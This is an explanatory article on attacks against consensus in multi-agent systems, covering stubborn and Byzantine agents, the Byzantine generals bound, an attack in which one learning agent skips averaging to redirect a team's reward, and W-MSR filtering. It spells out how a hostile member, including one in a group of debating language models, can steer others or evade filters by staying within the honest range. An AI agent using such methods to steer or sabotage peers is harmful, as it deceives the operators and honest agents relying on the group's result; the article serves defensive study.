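# Attacks on consensus in multi-agent systems, and how an adversarial minority steers a group

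## How agents reach consensus, and what one unyielding agent does to it

A multi-agent system consists of several programs or machines (agents) that act on their own information and exchange messages. Many such systems have to settle on a single result, such as a temperature reading, a direction of travel or the answer to a question. They use a consensus protocol, a rule by which agents repeatedly combine their own value or opinion with those of others until they agree. In an attack on consensus, one or a few participants break this rule while the others keep using their messages, and the group ends up with a result those few chose or with no result. An honest agent follows the protocol and pursues the group's goal. An adversary is a participating agent that pursues a different goal, either from the start or because someone took it over. Social psychologists study a similar effect in people,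 called minority influence, in which a small group changes the position of a larger one.

Engineers use consensus where no central computer can collect all the data, or where nobody wants one to. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a network of a million nodes in which each node can communicate with only six neighbours. A consensus protocol lets such a network average a million numbers using only messages between neighbours. Sensor networks use consensus to pool noisy measurements, vehicles to hold a formation, and parallel processors to balance their workloads. In learning systems, privacy can be another reason to use it. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, study agents that keep their individual rewards secret and exchange only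 the parameters of their estimates. In a newer use, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), most frameworks for such groups at that time treated wrong answers as unintended errors and made no provision for a hostile member.

### Averaging, voting and discussion

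In weighted averaging, each agent holds a number and moves it towards the numbers it receives each round. In voting, the agents keep their own answers and a final count determines the winner. In a discussion, they exchange arguments and revise their answers until enough of them agree. The system's designer chooses how many is enough. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), a comparison of decision rules for debating language models, uses thresholds of more than 50 percent, more than 66 percent, and 100 percent of the agents. Its voting rules range from one vote per agent to a scheme in which each agent divides up to 25 points among the candidate answers.

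In a vote, each agent's ballot counts once, but in a discussion a hostile agent can try to sway the others in every round. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) notes that a few traitors can swing a majority vote between two options only if the loyal voters are almost evenly split, in which case neither option could be called bad. In *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debating models in legal reasoning, negotiated consensus generally beat voting when the models had 30 billion parameters or more. Voting clearly won with models of about 8 billion, because agents under pressure to agree tended to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was badly flawed. The flawed reasoning came from mistaken agents rather than hostile ones, but a hostile agent could exploit the same tendency.

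### The averaging rule

Averaging is the easiest of these designs to analyse. Write x_i(t) for the value that agent i holds in round t. The rule is

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j c_ij x_j(t)

where c_ij is the weight that agent i gives to the value of agent j. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1, so every new value is a weighted average of old ones. In matrix form this is x(t+1) = Cx(t), where each row of C sums to 1. The statistician Morris DeGroot described the rule in 1974 as a model of how a panel of experts might pool its opinions, and control engineers later adopted it for machines.

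Repeated averaging usually, but not always, leads to agreement. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives a three-agent example in which it fails. Agent 1 takes the average of the other two and ignores its own value, while the other two copy agent 1. If agent 1 starts at 1 and the others at 0, they swap values every round and never agree. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, show the same failure in a ring with an even number of agents, each of which averages only its two neighbours. In both cases, the agents reach agreement if each gives a little weight to its own previous value. Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, give the general condition for agreement, which is that C must be primitive. This means that after some number of rounds, every agent's value depends on every agent's starting value.

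When that condition holds, all the values approach the same limit, Σ_i w_i x_i(0), where w_i is agent i's share of influence over the result. The shares add up to 1 and depend only on C, as the solution of wC = w. If the columns of C also sum to 1, each share is 1/n and the limit is the average of the n starting values. If each agent instead gives equal weight to all its neighbours in a network of two-way links, Ghaderi and Srikant show that an agent's share is proportional to its number of neighbours. An agent's position in the network can therefore give it more influence than others, even when every agent is honest.

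### One agent that stays at ten

In an example group of five agents, each agent hears all the others and gives a weight of 1/5 to every value, including its own. Four agents start at 0 and one starts at 10. If all five follow the rule, each computes (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 10)/5 = 2 in the first round, so they agree on the average of their starting values.

Suppose the fifth agent is stubborn, meaning that it sends its value to others but gives little or no weight to theirs, and that it keeps sending 10 whatever it receives. After the first round the four honest agents are at 2, as before. In the second round each of them computes (4 × 2 + 10)/5 = 3.6, and in the third 4.88. Each later round turns their shared value h into 0.8h + 2, which shrinks its distance to 10 by 20%, so the group converges to a consensus of 10. The distance is about 1.07 after ten rounds and 0.12 after twenty.

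The honest agents would end up at 10 whatever values they started with. After t rounds, each holds 0.8^t times their original average, plus (1 − 0.8^t) times 10, and the first term shrinks toward zero. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove the general case: if one agent always sends a constant c in a network that would otherwise reach consensus, every honest agent converges to c. Some honest agents give part of their weight to the adversary, so the weights they give to honest agents add up to less than 1. Each round therefore replaces a little of the honest agents' original values with c, and the process settles only when they all hold c. The adversary can choose any c. Olfati-Saber and colleagues described the same effect in 2007 and called the agent a leader, a term that fits when its operators want the other agents to follow it.

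A larger honest majority slows the adversary but does not stop it. If m of n agents are stubborn at the same value and all weights are equal, the gap between the honest agents' value and the stubborn value is multiplied by (n − m)/n each round. The table gives the value that the honest agents hold when they start at 0 and the stubborn agents stay at 10.

| Round | One stubborn agent in 5 | Two in 5 | One in 100 |
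|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 6.72 | 9.22 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 8.93 | 9.94 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 9.88 | 10.00 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 6.34 |
| 500 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.93 |

Every column ends at 10. Nothing holds the honest agents at their starting values, whereas the adversary repeats its own value each round, so its share of the group affects only how long the group takes to reach 10. Ghaderi and Srikant find the same pattern in connected networks of any shape. Extra stubborn agents make the values settle faster, and if they all hold the same opinion, the group still ends on it. The shape of the network also affects the speed. For a single fully stubborn agent, their upper bound on the convergence time grows in proportion to n when everyone hears everyone, and to n² in a ring. Speed matters because real systems stop at some point. A group of a hundred that halts after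 twenty rounds ends at 1.82, some distance from its honest average but still far from 10.

An agent can have this effect without being completely rigid. Ghaderi and Srikant also study partially stubborn agents. In each round, such an agent averages its neighbours' current values with its own starting value, which it counts K times. When K is small, it moves a long way towards the others and looks cooperative. If it is the only stubborn member, the whole group still ends at the agent's starting value, but takes longer to get there. In a fully connected group of 11, the remaining error takes 10 rounds to fall to a little over a third of its size when the agent is fully stubborn, and at least 111 rounds, by their lower bound, when K = 1.

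### Steering and blocking

The agent at 10 is steering the group by making the honest agents agree on the outcome it wants. An adversary may instead try blocking, which means keeping the honest agents from agreeing at all. Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that two stubborn agents with different values can block a group. If five agents are in a line, with one end fixed at 0 and the other at 10, the three honest agents between them settle at 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Ghaderi and Srikant show that in general each honest agent ends with a weighted average of the stubborn agents' values, with weights that depend on its position in the network. In a fully connected group with the same two stubborn agents, the three honest agents would agree on 5.

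A lone adversary can keep a group from settling by varying its message. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that consensus may fail when the false input is not constant. In the group of five, an adversary that alternates between sending 10 and 0 each round keeps the four honest agents swinging between about 5.56 and 4.44 indefinitely. Blocking agreement is even easier in a discussion that requires unanimity, where one participant can stop the group by refusing to agree. Under a simple majority rule, its refusal matters only if the others are already divided.

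Steering a group is harder to notice than blocking it, because a steered group still reaches an agreement that looks like any other. When a group is blocked, its operators can see that it has failed to finish and start looking for the cause.

### Byzantine agents and the 3f+1 bound

The adversaries so far sent the same message to everyone. Suppose the adversary in the group of five instead sends 10 to two of the honest agents and 0 to the other two. The first pair settles at 6 and the second at 4, so the two pairs never agree. A Byzantine agent is one that may behave arbitrarily, including by sending different messages to different neighbours. Much of the engineering literature has a separate term for the narrower type. *Resilient consensus for multi-agent systems subject to differential privacy requirements* (2018) uses "malicious" for an agent that breaks the update rule but sends the same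 value to all its neighbours. Malicious agents are therefore a subset of Byzantine agents.

The name comes from the story Lamport and colleagues used to state the problem. Generals camped around a city communicate by messenger, and some of the generals are traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that must be the order he sent.

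This is impossible with three generals if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first, "he said retreat". The first lieutenant must attack, since a loyal commander told him to. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to the first lieutenant and "retreat" to the second, who truthfully passes on what he heard. The first lieutenant receives the same two messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning the second retreats, so the two loyal generals act differently.

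Lamport and colleagues extend this result to larger armies by having each of three generals simulate up to f generals. A method that coped with f traitors among 3f generals would also cope with one among three, which is impossible. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine agents. The same bound holds for approximate agreement, such as when the generals need only attack within ten minutes of one another. The bound no longer applies if messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, because a traitor then can't misreport what someone else said.

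A solution exists for four generals when one is a traitor. Each lieutenant relays the commander's order to the other two, then takes the majority of the three versions he holds. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still holds two true copies and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants all hold the same three versions and reach the same decision. When some generals cannot reach one another directly, Pasqualetti and colleagues cite the further condition that the traitors number fewer than half the network's connectivity, which is the number of separate paths that link any two members.

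Five agents with one adversary satisfy the bound, since 5 is more than 4, but the averaging group still went to 10. The bound specifies when some protocol can succeed, and a group that runs a different one can still fail. In the generals' method, the loyal members agree on a single value for each participant and then apply a robust rule such as a majority or a median. The median of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 is 0. Plain averaging includes the adversary's value again in every round without checking it. Signatures would not help, because the stubborn agent forges nothing and openly sends its 10 to everyone.

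An adversary does its damage through repeated exchanges, as a remark by Pasqualetti and colleagues shows. If every agent hears every other and must broadcast the same value to everyone, the group can compute its result from the first exchange and stop, so an adversary has no later exchange to influence. In the example, that result would be 2. Most networks lack those direct links, which is why they iterate. One answer is resilient consensus, a protocol with a proven limit on what a given number of adversaries can do. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) covers a family of such protocols in which agents discard the most extreme values before they average.

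Groups of language models fit the classical theory less well. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the classical guarantees inapplicable because they assume deterministic, verifiable agents and a fixed number of traitors, whereas models answer with some randomness and a compromise can spread from one to the next. This objection holds for the guarantees but not for the bound itself, whose proof assumes nothing about how traitors behave. The weak point is the assumption that loyal generals carry out their algorithm exactly. A well-meaning language model may garble a message it was supposed to relay, and it then counts as one of the f faults even though nobody has attacked it.

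### Agents that learn, and when an attack happens

Some of the systems under attack learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, such as the positions of all the robots on a floor. It chooses an action, such as a move to the left, and receives a reward, which is a numerical score for the result. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards discounted. Because a good move may bring a reward only much later, the agent also learns a value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from a given state. Errors in the value function directly affect behaviour, because the agent makes an action more likely when it turns out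 better than the value function predicted.

When several agents learn together, the goal may be the highest average reward for the team, even though each agent sees only its own reward. In the algorithm that Figura and colleagues examine, the agents handle this by averaging the parameters of their value functions and reward estimates with those of the others, using the rule given above. These parameters take the place of the single number that moves towards 10 in the five-agent example, and they encode what the agents take to be worth doing.

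A training-time attack corrupts what the honest agents learn. The harm can outlast the attacker, because the honest agents keep their corrupted policies unless someone retrains them. In the 2021 attack, for example, the adversary takes part in training but skips the averaging step. A test-time attack exploits the honest agents after they have finished learning. The adversary may need only permitted actions, chosen so that the others respond badly. Researchers call a learned strategy for choosing such actions an adversarial policy. A hostile participant in a conversation between language models normally mounts a test-time attack too, because the conversation changes the text the models read but not their parameters.

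## One agent that ignores the others: the 2021 attack on consensus-based learning

In the group of five, a stubborn agent moved a single number to 10. Figura and colleagues showed in 2021 that such an agent can also change what a group of learning agents works towards. They attacked an algorithm that Zhang, Yang and colleagues designed in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018) for agents that cooperate without revealing their rewards. The stubborn agent learns from its own reward and sends its parameters to the others as usual, but never averages in theirs. The other agents then learn to maximise the stubborn agent's reward instead of the team's.

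### Private rewards and a shared aim

Zhang and colleagues consider N agents that share an environment and communicate over a network whose links may change over time. Every agent sees the full state of the environment and the actions of all the others. Each agent's reward is private, and the rewards may belong to quite different tasks, but all the agents aim to maximise the average of the N rewards over the long run.

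This aim sometimes requires an agent to accept a loss. If a delivery robot loses 1 unit of reward by waiting at a narrow passage, and another robot gains 3 as a result, the team gains overall. The first robot cannot work this out from its own reward, so it needs some information about the other robot's.

A central controller could collect all the rewards and learn as a single agent. Zhang and colleagues reject that design partly because the traffic to and from the controller could make the system harder to scale and more vulnerable to malicious attacks. They list "robustness against malicious attacks" among the advantages of their own algorithms. Removing the controller eliminates a single point of failure, but their convergence proofs assume that every agent carries out the averaging step, and an adversary inside the network can skip it.

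The agents instead exchange the parameters of two estimates. One is of the team's average reward for each state and joint action, and the other, called the critic, is of the value function for that reward. In the version for which Zhang and colleagues prove convergence, both estimates are linear. A list of features φ(s) describes each state s, for example by the distances between robots, and the estimated value is the weighted sum V(s; v) = v·φ(s), where the parameters v are the weights. The reward estimate R(s, a; λ) = λ·f(s, a) works the same way, with features f of the state and the joint action a. All agents use the same features, so it makes sense to average their weights. Each agent keeps its policy parameters, θ, to itself.

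### One round of the algorithm

Algorithms of this type are called actor-critic algorithms. The critic estimates how good a state is, and the actor is the policy the agent adjusts in response. Figura and colleagues use a version that discounts later rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. In each round, the agents act in state s and the environment moves to a new state s′. Agent i then takes five steps, in which α and β are small numbers called step sizes.

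1. It moves its estimate of the team reward towards the reward r_i that it has just received: λ̃_i = λ_i + α (r_i − R(s, a; λ_i)) f(s, a).
2. It updates its critic. It first computes δ_i = r_i + γV(s′; v_i) − V(s; v_i), which measures how much better things went than the critic predicted, and then sets ṽ_i = v_i + α δ_i φ(s).
3. It updates its policy. It computes the same kind of error with the estimated team reward in place of its own, Δ_i = R(s, a; λ_i) + γV(s′; v_i) − V(s; v_i), and adds β Δ_i ψ_i to θ_i. Here ψ_i is the direction of change that makes the action it has just taken more likely.
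4. It sends λ̃_i and ṽ_i to its neighbours.
5. It averages what it holds with what it receives: λ_i = Σ_j c_ij λ̃_j and v_i = Σ_j c_ij ṽ_j.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the critic's estimates are −20 for the old state and −17 for the new one, and the agent received a reward of −2. Then δ_i = −2 − 15.3 + 20 = 2.7, so the agent raises its estimate for the old state. If it estimates the team reward at −3, then Δ_i = −3 − 15.3 + 20 = 1.7. Because Δ_i is positive, the move went better for the team than expected, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat it.

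The first two steps use only the agent's own reward, so on their own they would leave the group with N estimates, each based on a single agent's reward. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe these local steps as generally biased with respect to the team's objective, and the averaging step as the correction for that bias. The policy update needs the estimated team reward because the agents never average their policies, so nothing would correct an update based only on an agent's own reward.

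As in plain averaging, all agents count equally only if the weights are balanced. The weights an agent gives must add up to 1, and so must the weights it receives from itself and all the others. Zhang and colleagues require this balance on average. One rule they suggest gives each neighbour a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of the two agents' neighbour counts, and leaves the remaining weight for the agent's own value. An agent needs only local information to apply this rule, but the balance holds only if every agent applies it.

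Under these conditions, and with the policies held fixed, every agent's parameters converge to those that a learner with access to everyone's rewards would reach. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the policies converge. The policies settle close to a local optimum for the team if the linear estimates fit well.

### The attack

The adversary is an ordinary participant. It sees the states and joint actions, as every agent does, and controls its own policy, parameters and outgoing messages. It doesn't need to know the other agents' rewards or policies, and it doesn't tamper with messages between them.

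The adversary carries out the first four steps like an honest agent but skips the fifth. Since it never mixes in other agents' parameters, its reward estimate and critic come to represent only its own reward. It can also falsify that reward by using any numbers it likes in the first two steps. The honest agents do not know that an adversary is present, and they keep averaging its parameters with their own.

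When the adversary skips the fifth step, the weights no longer balance. In a fully connected group of five with equal weights, each honest agent receives a weight of 1/5 from each of the four honest agents, including itself, and none from the adversary, for a total of 0.8. The adversary receives 4/5 from the honest agents and 1 from itself, for a total of 1.8.

The honest agents would struggle to notice this. The adversary's messages have the right form and come from a real learning process that responds to real events. An honest agent with an unusual task would also send parameters that differ from everyone else's, at least early in training. The agents cannot check the messages against the rewards behind them, because the algorithm keeps rewards private.

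### Theorems 1 and 2

The first theorem holds the policies fixed and asks where the estimates end up. Write R_j for the list of the adversary's expected rewards, with one entry for each combination of state and joint action. Let F be the table of features for the same combinations, and let D be a diagonal matrix that records how often each combination occurs. Figura and colleagues prove that the reward parameters λ of every agent, honest or not, converge to the single solution of

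Fᵀ D (R_j − Fλ) = 0

This is the condition for a weighted least-squares fit. The estimate Fλ comes as close to R_j as the features allow, and errors count more in situations that occur more often. The corresponding theorem of Zhang and colleagues has the same equation, with the average of all the agents' rewards in place of R_j.

The critics converge in the same way, to the solution of

Φᵀ D_s (g_j + γPΦv − Φv) = 0

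Here Φ is the table of state features, D_s is how often each state occurs, g_j contains the adversary's expected reward in each state, and P contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The solution v is the critic the adversary would have learned as the only agent in the network. The honest agents' rewards appear in neither equation.

The proof rests on three lemmas. The first shows that no agent's parameters grow without limit. The second shows that the adversary's parameters converge. Because the adversary uses nothing from the other agents, it is an ordinary single learner with a fixed reward, and such a learner is known to converge when its estimates are linear. The third shows that the disagreement between the agents shrinks to zero. Together, the second and third lemmas imply that all the agents' parameters converge to the same point as the adversary's. Figura and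 colleagues take the third lemma from Zhang and colleagues' proof for the honest case, so the property that lets an honest network agree also leads the network under attack to the adversary's values.

The second theorem lets the policies change. The policy step size β shrinks faster than α, so the critics adapt quickly enough for the first theorem to apply as if the policies were fixed. Each honest agent then improves its policy using a reward estimate and a critic that both reflect the adversary's interests. The policies converge to a point that, up to the errors of the linear estimates, is a local maximum of the adversary's total reward. The honest agents follow their instructions throughout, yet the adversary steers the group, in the sense used earlier, by determining which outcomes they agree are worth pursuing.

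### Why the honest rewards leave no trace

In plain averaging, an honest agent brings in information only once, as its starting value. A learning agent receives a new reward in every round, but the theorem shows that honest rewards do not hold the adversary off, even partly, because the step sizes shrink towards zero while the averaging weights stay the same size. Convergence proofs of this kind require the step sizes to add up to infinity, so that a learner can travel as far as it needs to, and their squares to add up to a finite number, so that random noise dies away. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions.

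A simplified model with one number per agent illustrates the effect, though it is not part of the proof. Five fully connected agents estimate their average reward. Four honest agents always receive 0 and the fifth always receives 10, so the correct answer is 2. In each round, every agent moves its estimate a fraction a of the way towards its own reward, then replaces it with the average of all five estimates. If all five follow this rule, their estimates settle at 2 for any value of a.

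Now let the fifth agent skip the averaging and hold its estimate at 10. If the honest agents' estimate is h, learning reduces it to (1 − a)h, and averaging then gives 0.8(1 − a)h + 2. The estimate stops moving when these two effects cancel, at

h = 2/(0.2 + 0.8a)

| Step size a | Honest estimate with everyone averaging | Honest estimate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
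| 0.1 | 2.00 | 7.14 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 9.62 |
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 9.96 |

Averaging still closes 20 percent of the gap to 10 in every round, but learning now pulls the estimate back towards 0 by the fraction a. As a shrinks, the pull of learning weakens while the pull of averaging stays the same. With a step size of 1/t in round t, the honest estimate is about 9.6 after a hundred rounds and 9.96 after a thousand. With a constant step size, the honest rewards keep a little influence, but at a = 0.1 the estimate is still more than three times the correct answer.

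The adversary's learning steps shrink at the same rate as everyone else's, but nothing undoes them, so they add up until it has learned its reward completely. The effect of an honest agent's step fades because, in each later round, the adversary discards its share and the honest agents together keep only 80 percent of what was left. About 11 percent remains after ten rounds and 1 percent after twenty. Without an adversary, balanced averaging spreads each step over the group and preserves the total, so the honest agents' steps also accumulate.

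Recovery is much slower than capture in this model. Suppose the operators remove the adversary after a thousand rounds and the remaining four agents continue with steps of 1/t. Their estimate takes roughly another thousand rounds to fall from 9.96 to 5, and it does not reach 1 until about round 10,000. By then the steps are so small that the estimate barely changes from one round to the next.

Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, had already analysed the same mechanism in a different problem. There, each agent has a private cost function, and the group looks for the point that minimises the average cost. The agents alternate between averaging their estimates and taking steps, which shrink over time, to reduce their own costs. They show that when the weights are unbalanced but lead to fixed shares of influence, the group minimises a sum of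 the costs weighted by those shares. An agent that ignores all the others, and whose messages reach everyone directly or through others, has a share of 1 and the rest have a share of 0, so the group minimises only that agent's cost.

### Five agents on a grid

Figura and colleagues tested the attack in a simulation of five agents on a 6-by-6 grid. Each agent has its own target cell and can move left, right, up or down, or stay put. The agents' positions give about 60.5 million (36⁵) possible states. An agent's reward at each step is −1 for every horizontal or vertical move between it and its target, and −1 for every agent it collides with, so the best possible reward is 0.

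The network was fully connected, with weights of 1/5. Figura and colleagues trained the agents for 200 episodes, each starting from random positions and ending when the agents had reached their targets or after 1,000 steps. They compared a run in which all five agents followed the algorithm with a run in which agent 1 learned from its own reward and skipped the averaging.

Without an adversary, all five agents learned to reach their targets by nearly the best routes. In the attacked network, the adversary also learned a near-optimal policy, but the other four agents performed poorly. In the final positions the paper shows, only agent 1 is on its target. The team's average return was clearly lower than in the run without an adversary. That average, as the paper defines it, includes the adversary's own good result, so the drop understates the four honest agents' loss.

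The estimated reward still converged under attack, although more slowly. An operator who judged the training by whether the estimates had settled would have seen a delay and then apparent success. Each honest agent could see its own poor rewards, which were direct evidence that something was wrong. But an agent in a healthy team can also receive low rewards, since it may have to give way so that others gain more. An agent that knows only its own reward and a supposed team average cannot easily tell the two situations apart.

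### Neglect and sabotage

The four honest agents failed even though the adversary was not rewarded for their failure. Its reward depends only on its distance to its own target and on its own collisions. In an honest team, a move that brings agent 3 one cell closer to its target raises the team's average reward by 0.2, so agent 3 learns to make such moves. That move doesn't change the adversary's reward, so once the shared estimates describe the adversary's reward, agent 3 has no reason to prefer its target to any other cell.

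The only useful thing the honest agents can learn from such estimates is to avoid the adversary, because collisions with it are still penalized, while collisions among themselves no longer count. Otherwise, their behaviour depends on their initial policies and the noise of training. They fail in this experiment because the adversary ignores their objectives.

So the harm depends on how far the adversary's reward departs from the team's. If agent 1's reward had required the others to reach their targets, they would have learned to reach them. An adversary could also do more harm by falsifying its reward than by ignoring the others. If it trained its parameters on a reward that rises as the others move away from their targets, the honest agents would learn from the shared estimates to move away. The adversary would need to know or guess where those targets are.

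Later grid experiments in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) include an adversary of this kind. It trains its shared critic on the negative of the other agents' rewards, and their returns go down. This is stronger evidence of sabotage than the first experiment provides, but this attacker must know the other agents' rewards, which the original algorithm keeps private. The greedy adversary in the first experiment needs only its own reward.

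Even a well-informed adversary can't choose the other agents' actions. It can only supply a reward, which they then optimise. If the features cannot express that reward, the honest agents learn the closest fit to it, and their policies may stop at a local maximum that the adversary would not have chosen.

### Limits of the result

The theorems assume exactly one adversary. If two agents in the fully connected network of five were adversaries with different rewards, then with equal weights and shrinking steps the three honest agents would move toward the midpoint between the adversaries' parameters. Because the equations for the estimates are linear in the reward, that midpoint corresponds to the average of the adversaries' rewards, and the honest agents' own rewards would still have no effect. In a sparser network, honest agents in different positions could settle on different mixtures of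 the two adversaries' rewards, as they do in plain averaging with two stubborn agents, and so fail to agree on a common aim.

The adversary in the theorems also sends the same parameters to all its neighbours and pursues a fixed objective, so it is malicious rather than fully Byzantine. Figura and colleagues asked whether a single agent could prevent convergence or redirect the group, and their theorems show only that it can redirect the group. That danger remains when the attacker is less restricted, since an attacker who is free to do more can still choose this attack. But a defence designed only against this adversary might fail against a less restricted one.

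A larger gap between the proofs and the experiment is that the proofs apply only to linear estimates, while the policies, critics and reward estimates in the grid simulation are neural networks with two hidden layers. Zhang and colleagues point out that learning a value function with nonlinear estimates can fail to converge even for a single agent. Part of the argument still applies to neural networks. If averaging brings the honest networks' parameters to those of the adversary's network, they compute the same function as the adversary's. But there is no proof that the adversary's own learning will converge.

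The experiment is small, covering one task and one fully connected group in which the adversary makes up a fifth of the members. Figura and colleagues present the results as curves and pictures of final positions, without a table of returns, which makes the size of the loss hard to compare with later work. They also do not vary the number of honest agents or the shape of the network. The theory predicts that a larger or sparser network would end up in the same place, but not how quickly. A training run that stops early might leave a large network only partly captured, like the hundred averaging agents that had moved only to 1.82 after twenty rounds.

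The honest agents have no simple defence. They could refuse to average with any agent whose parameters look unusual, but then honest agents with unusual tasks would no longer influence the team's aim. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove a general form of this conflict, showing that a distributed optimisation algorithm that always finds the optimum when every agent is honest cannot also withstand carefully constructed attacks. *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, by Ye, Figura and colleagues, describes a repaired learning algorithm that therefore aims to bound the adversary's effect.

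## Discarding extreme values: the repaired learning algorithm

The repair builds on a filter that engineers developed for plain numbers. Each honest agent discards the most extreme values it has received before averaging, so it ignores a 10 when all the other values are near 2. The best-known version is the weighted mean-subsequence-reduced (W-MSR) rule, which Heath LeBlanc and three co-authors published in 2013 in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*.

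### The W-MSR rule

The designers choose a number F, the largest number of adversaries they expect. In each round, an honest agent takes four steps.

1. It sorts the values its neighbours have sent.
2. It discards the F largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It discards the F smallest of the values below its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
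4. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and whatever is left.

The agent does not need to know the network's structure and does not try to identify the adversaries. If F is 0, the rule is plain averaging, as *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) points out.

The filter keeps the honest agents' values within the range of their starting values, as long as no honest agent has more than F adversaries among its neighbours. Suppose an adversary's value is higher than an honest agent's own and survives the second step. The agent must then have discarded F values at least as high. At most F − 1 of those came from adversaries, because another adversary sent the surviving value, so at least one honest neighbour has a value at least as high as the surviving one. The same argument applies to values lower than the agent's own.

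The idea goes back to approximate agreement, a problem Danny Dolev and colleagues studied in 1986. Several processors each start with a real number and must end up within a chosen small distance of one another, at values inside the range of the honest processors' starting numbers. In the 1986 solution, each processor collects everyone's number, discards the f highest and the f lowest, averages a selection of the rest, and repeats. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the filter to groups of language models and traces it to the 1986 paper and to 1994 work by Kieckhafer and Azadmanesh. The older rules removed extreme values regardless of the agent's own value, but under W-MSR, as *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) explains, an agent discards only values more extreme than its own.

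Suppose four honest agents start at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and an adversary always sends 10. All five are connected to one another, with F = 1 and equal weights. The agent at 0 discards the 10, has nothing below its own value to discard, and averages 0, 1, 2 and 3 to get 1.5. The agents at 1, 2 and 3 each discard the 10 and the 0, and average 1, 2 and 3 to get 2. These three then stay at 2, and the fourth converges to 2. Under plain averaging, all four would have converged to 10.

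The honest agents' starting values average 1.5, though, so the adversary has moved the result by half a unit without any honest agent using its value. The honest agents discarded the 10 as the highest value and so kept the 3, while most of them still discarded the 0 as the lowest.

The adversary can do slightly better by staying inside the honest range. If it sends 3 in the first round, the honest agent at 3 keeps that value, because it is not above the agent's own, and moves to 2.25 instead of 2. If the adversary then matches the highest honest value in every round, the group settles at 2.1.

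| What the fifth agent sends | Honest values after one round | Where they settle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in every round | 1.5, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 |
| The highest honest value each round | 1.5, 2, 2, 2.25 | 2.1 |
| The lowest honest value each round | 0.75, 1, 1, 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Nothing (four honest agents only) | 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.5 |

An adversary that stays within the range of the honest agents' values sends numbers an honest agent could have sent, so no filter based on the numbers alone could identify it. It can still steer the group within that range, which matters more when the honest agents start further apart.

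### Networks with enough links

Discarding values also discards information, which can prevent agreement in a sparse network even when no agent is hostile. Suppose six agents, none of them hostile, form two triangles, and each agent also has a link to one agent in the other triangle. One triangle starts at 0, the other starts at 10, and F is 1. Each agent at 0 receives 0, 0 and 10, discards the 10 and stays at 0. Each agent at 10 discards the only 0 it receives and stays at 10, so the two triangles never agree.

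This network has three separate paths between any two agents, so it meets the older connectivity condition for coping with one traitor. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* also uses a network without adversaries to show that high connectivity is not enough for W-MSR. The survey describes the stronger condition that W-MSR needs as a trade-off for using a rule that takes little computation.

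Suppose three of the six agents are hubs with links to everyone, and the other three have links only to the hubs. This takes 12 links instead of 9. If the hubs start at 0 and the others at 10, each non-hub receives three 0s, can discard only one, and moves to 3.3. Each hub receives three 10s, discards one, and moves to 4. The gap shrinks from 10 to less than 1 in one round.

Graph robustness measures this difference. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The linked triangles are only 1-robust, since each agent has one neighbour outside its triangle. The hub network is 3-robust. The smaller of any two non-overlapping groups has at most three members. If it includes a hub, that hub has at least three neighbours outside the group. If it doesn't, all three hubs are outside the group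 and are neighbours of every member.

How robust a network must be depends on how one counts the adversaries. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) sets out the results of LeBlanc and his co-authors:

- If each honest agent has at most F malicious neighbours, who send everyone the same value, (2F + 1)-robustness is sufficient. A large network may then contain many more than F adversaries in total.
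- If the whole network contains at most F Byzantine agents, (2F + 1)-robustness is again sufficient.
- If the whole network contains at most F malicious agents, a finer condition called (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness is both necessary and sufficient.

The finer condition also concerns two non-overlapping groups. The network passes if every member of one group has at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group, or if at least F + 1 members of the two groups combined have that many neighbours outside their own group. The linked triangles fail this condition for F = 1 because no agent has two neighbours outside its triangle.

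A network that tolerates F malicious agents in every neighbourhood also tolerates F in total, so the finer condition is still necessary in the per-neighbourhood case. It may not be sufficient, and according to the survey, even some 2F-robust networks fail.

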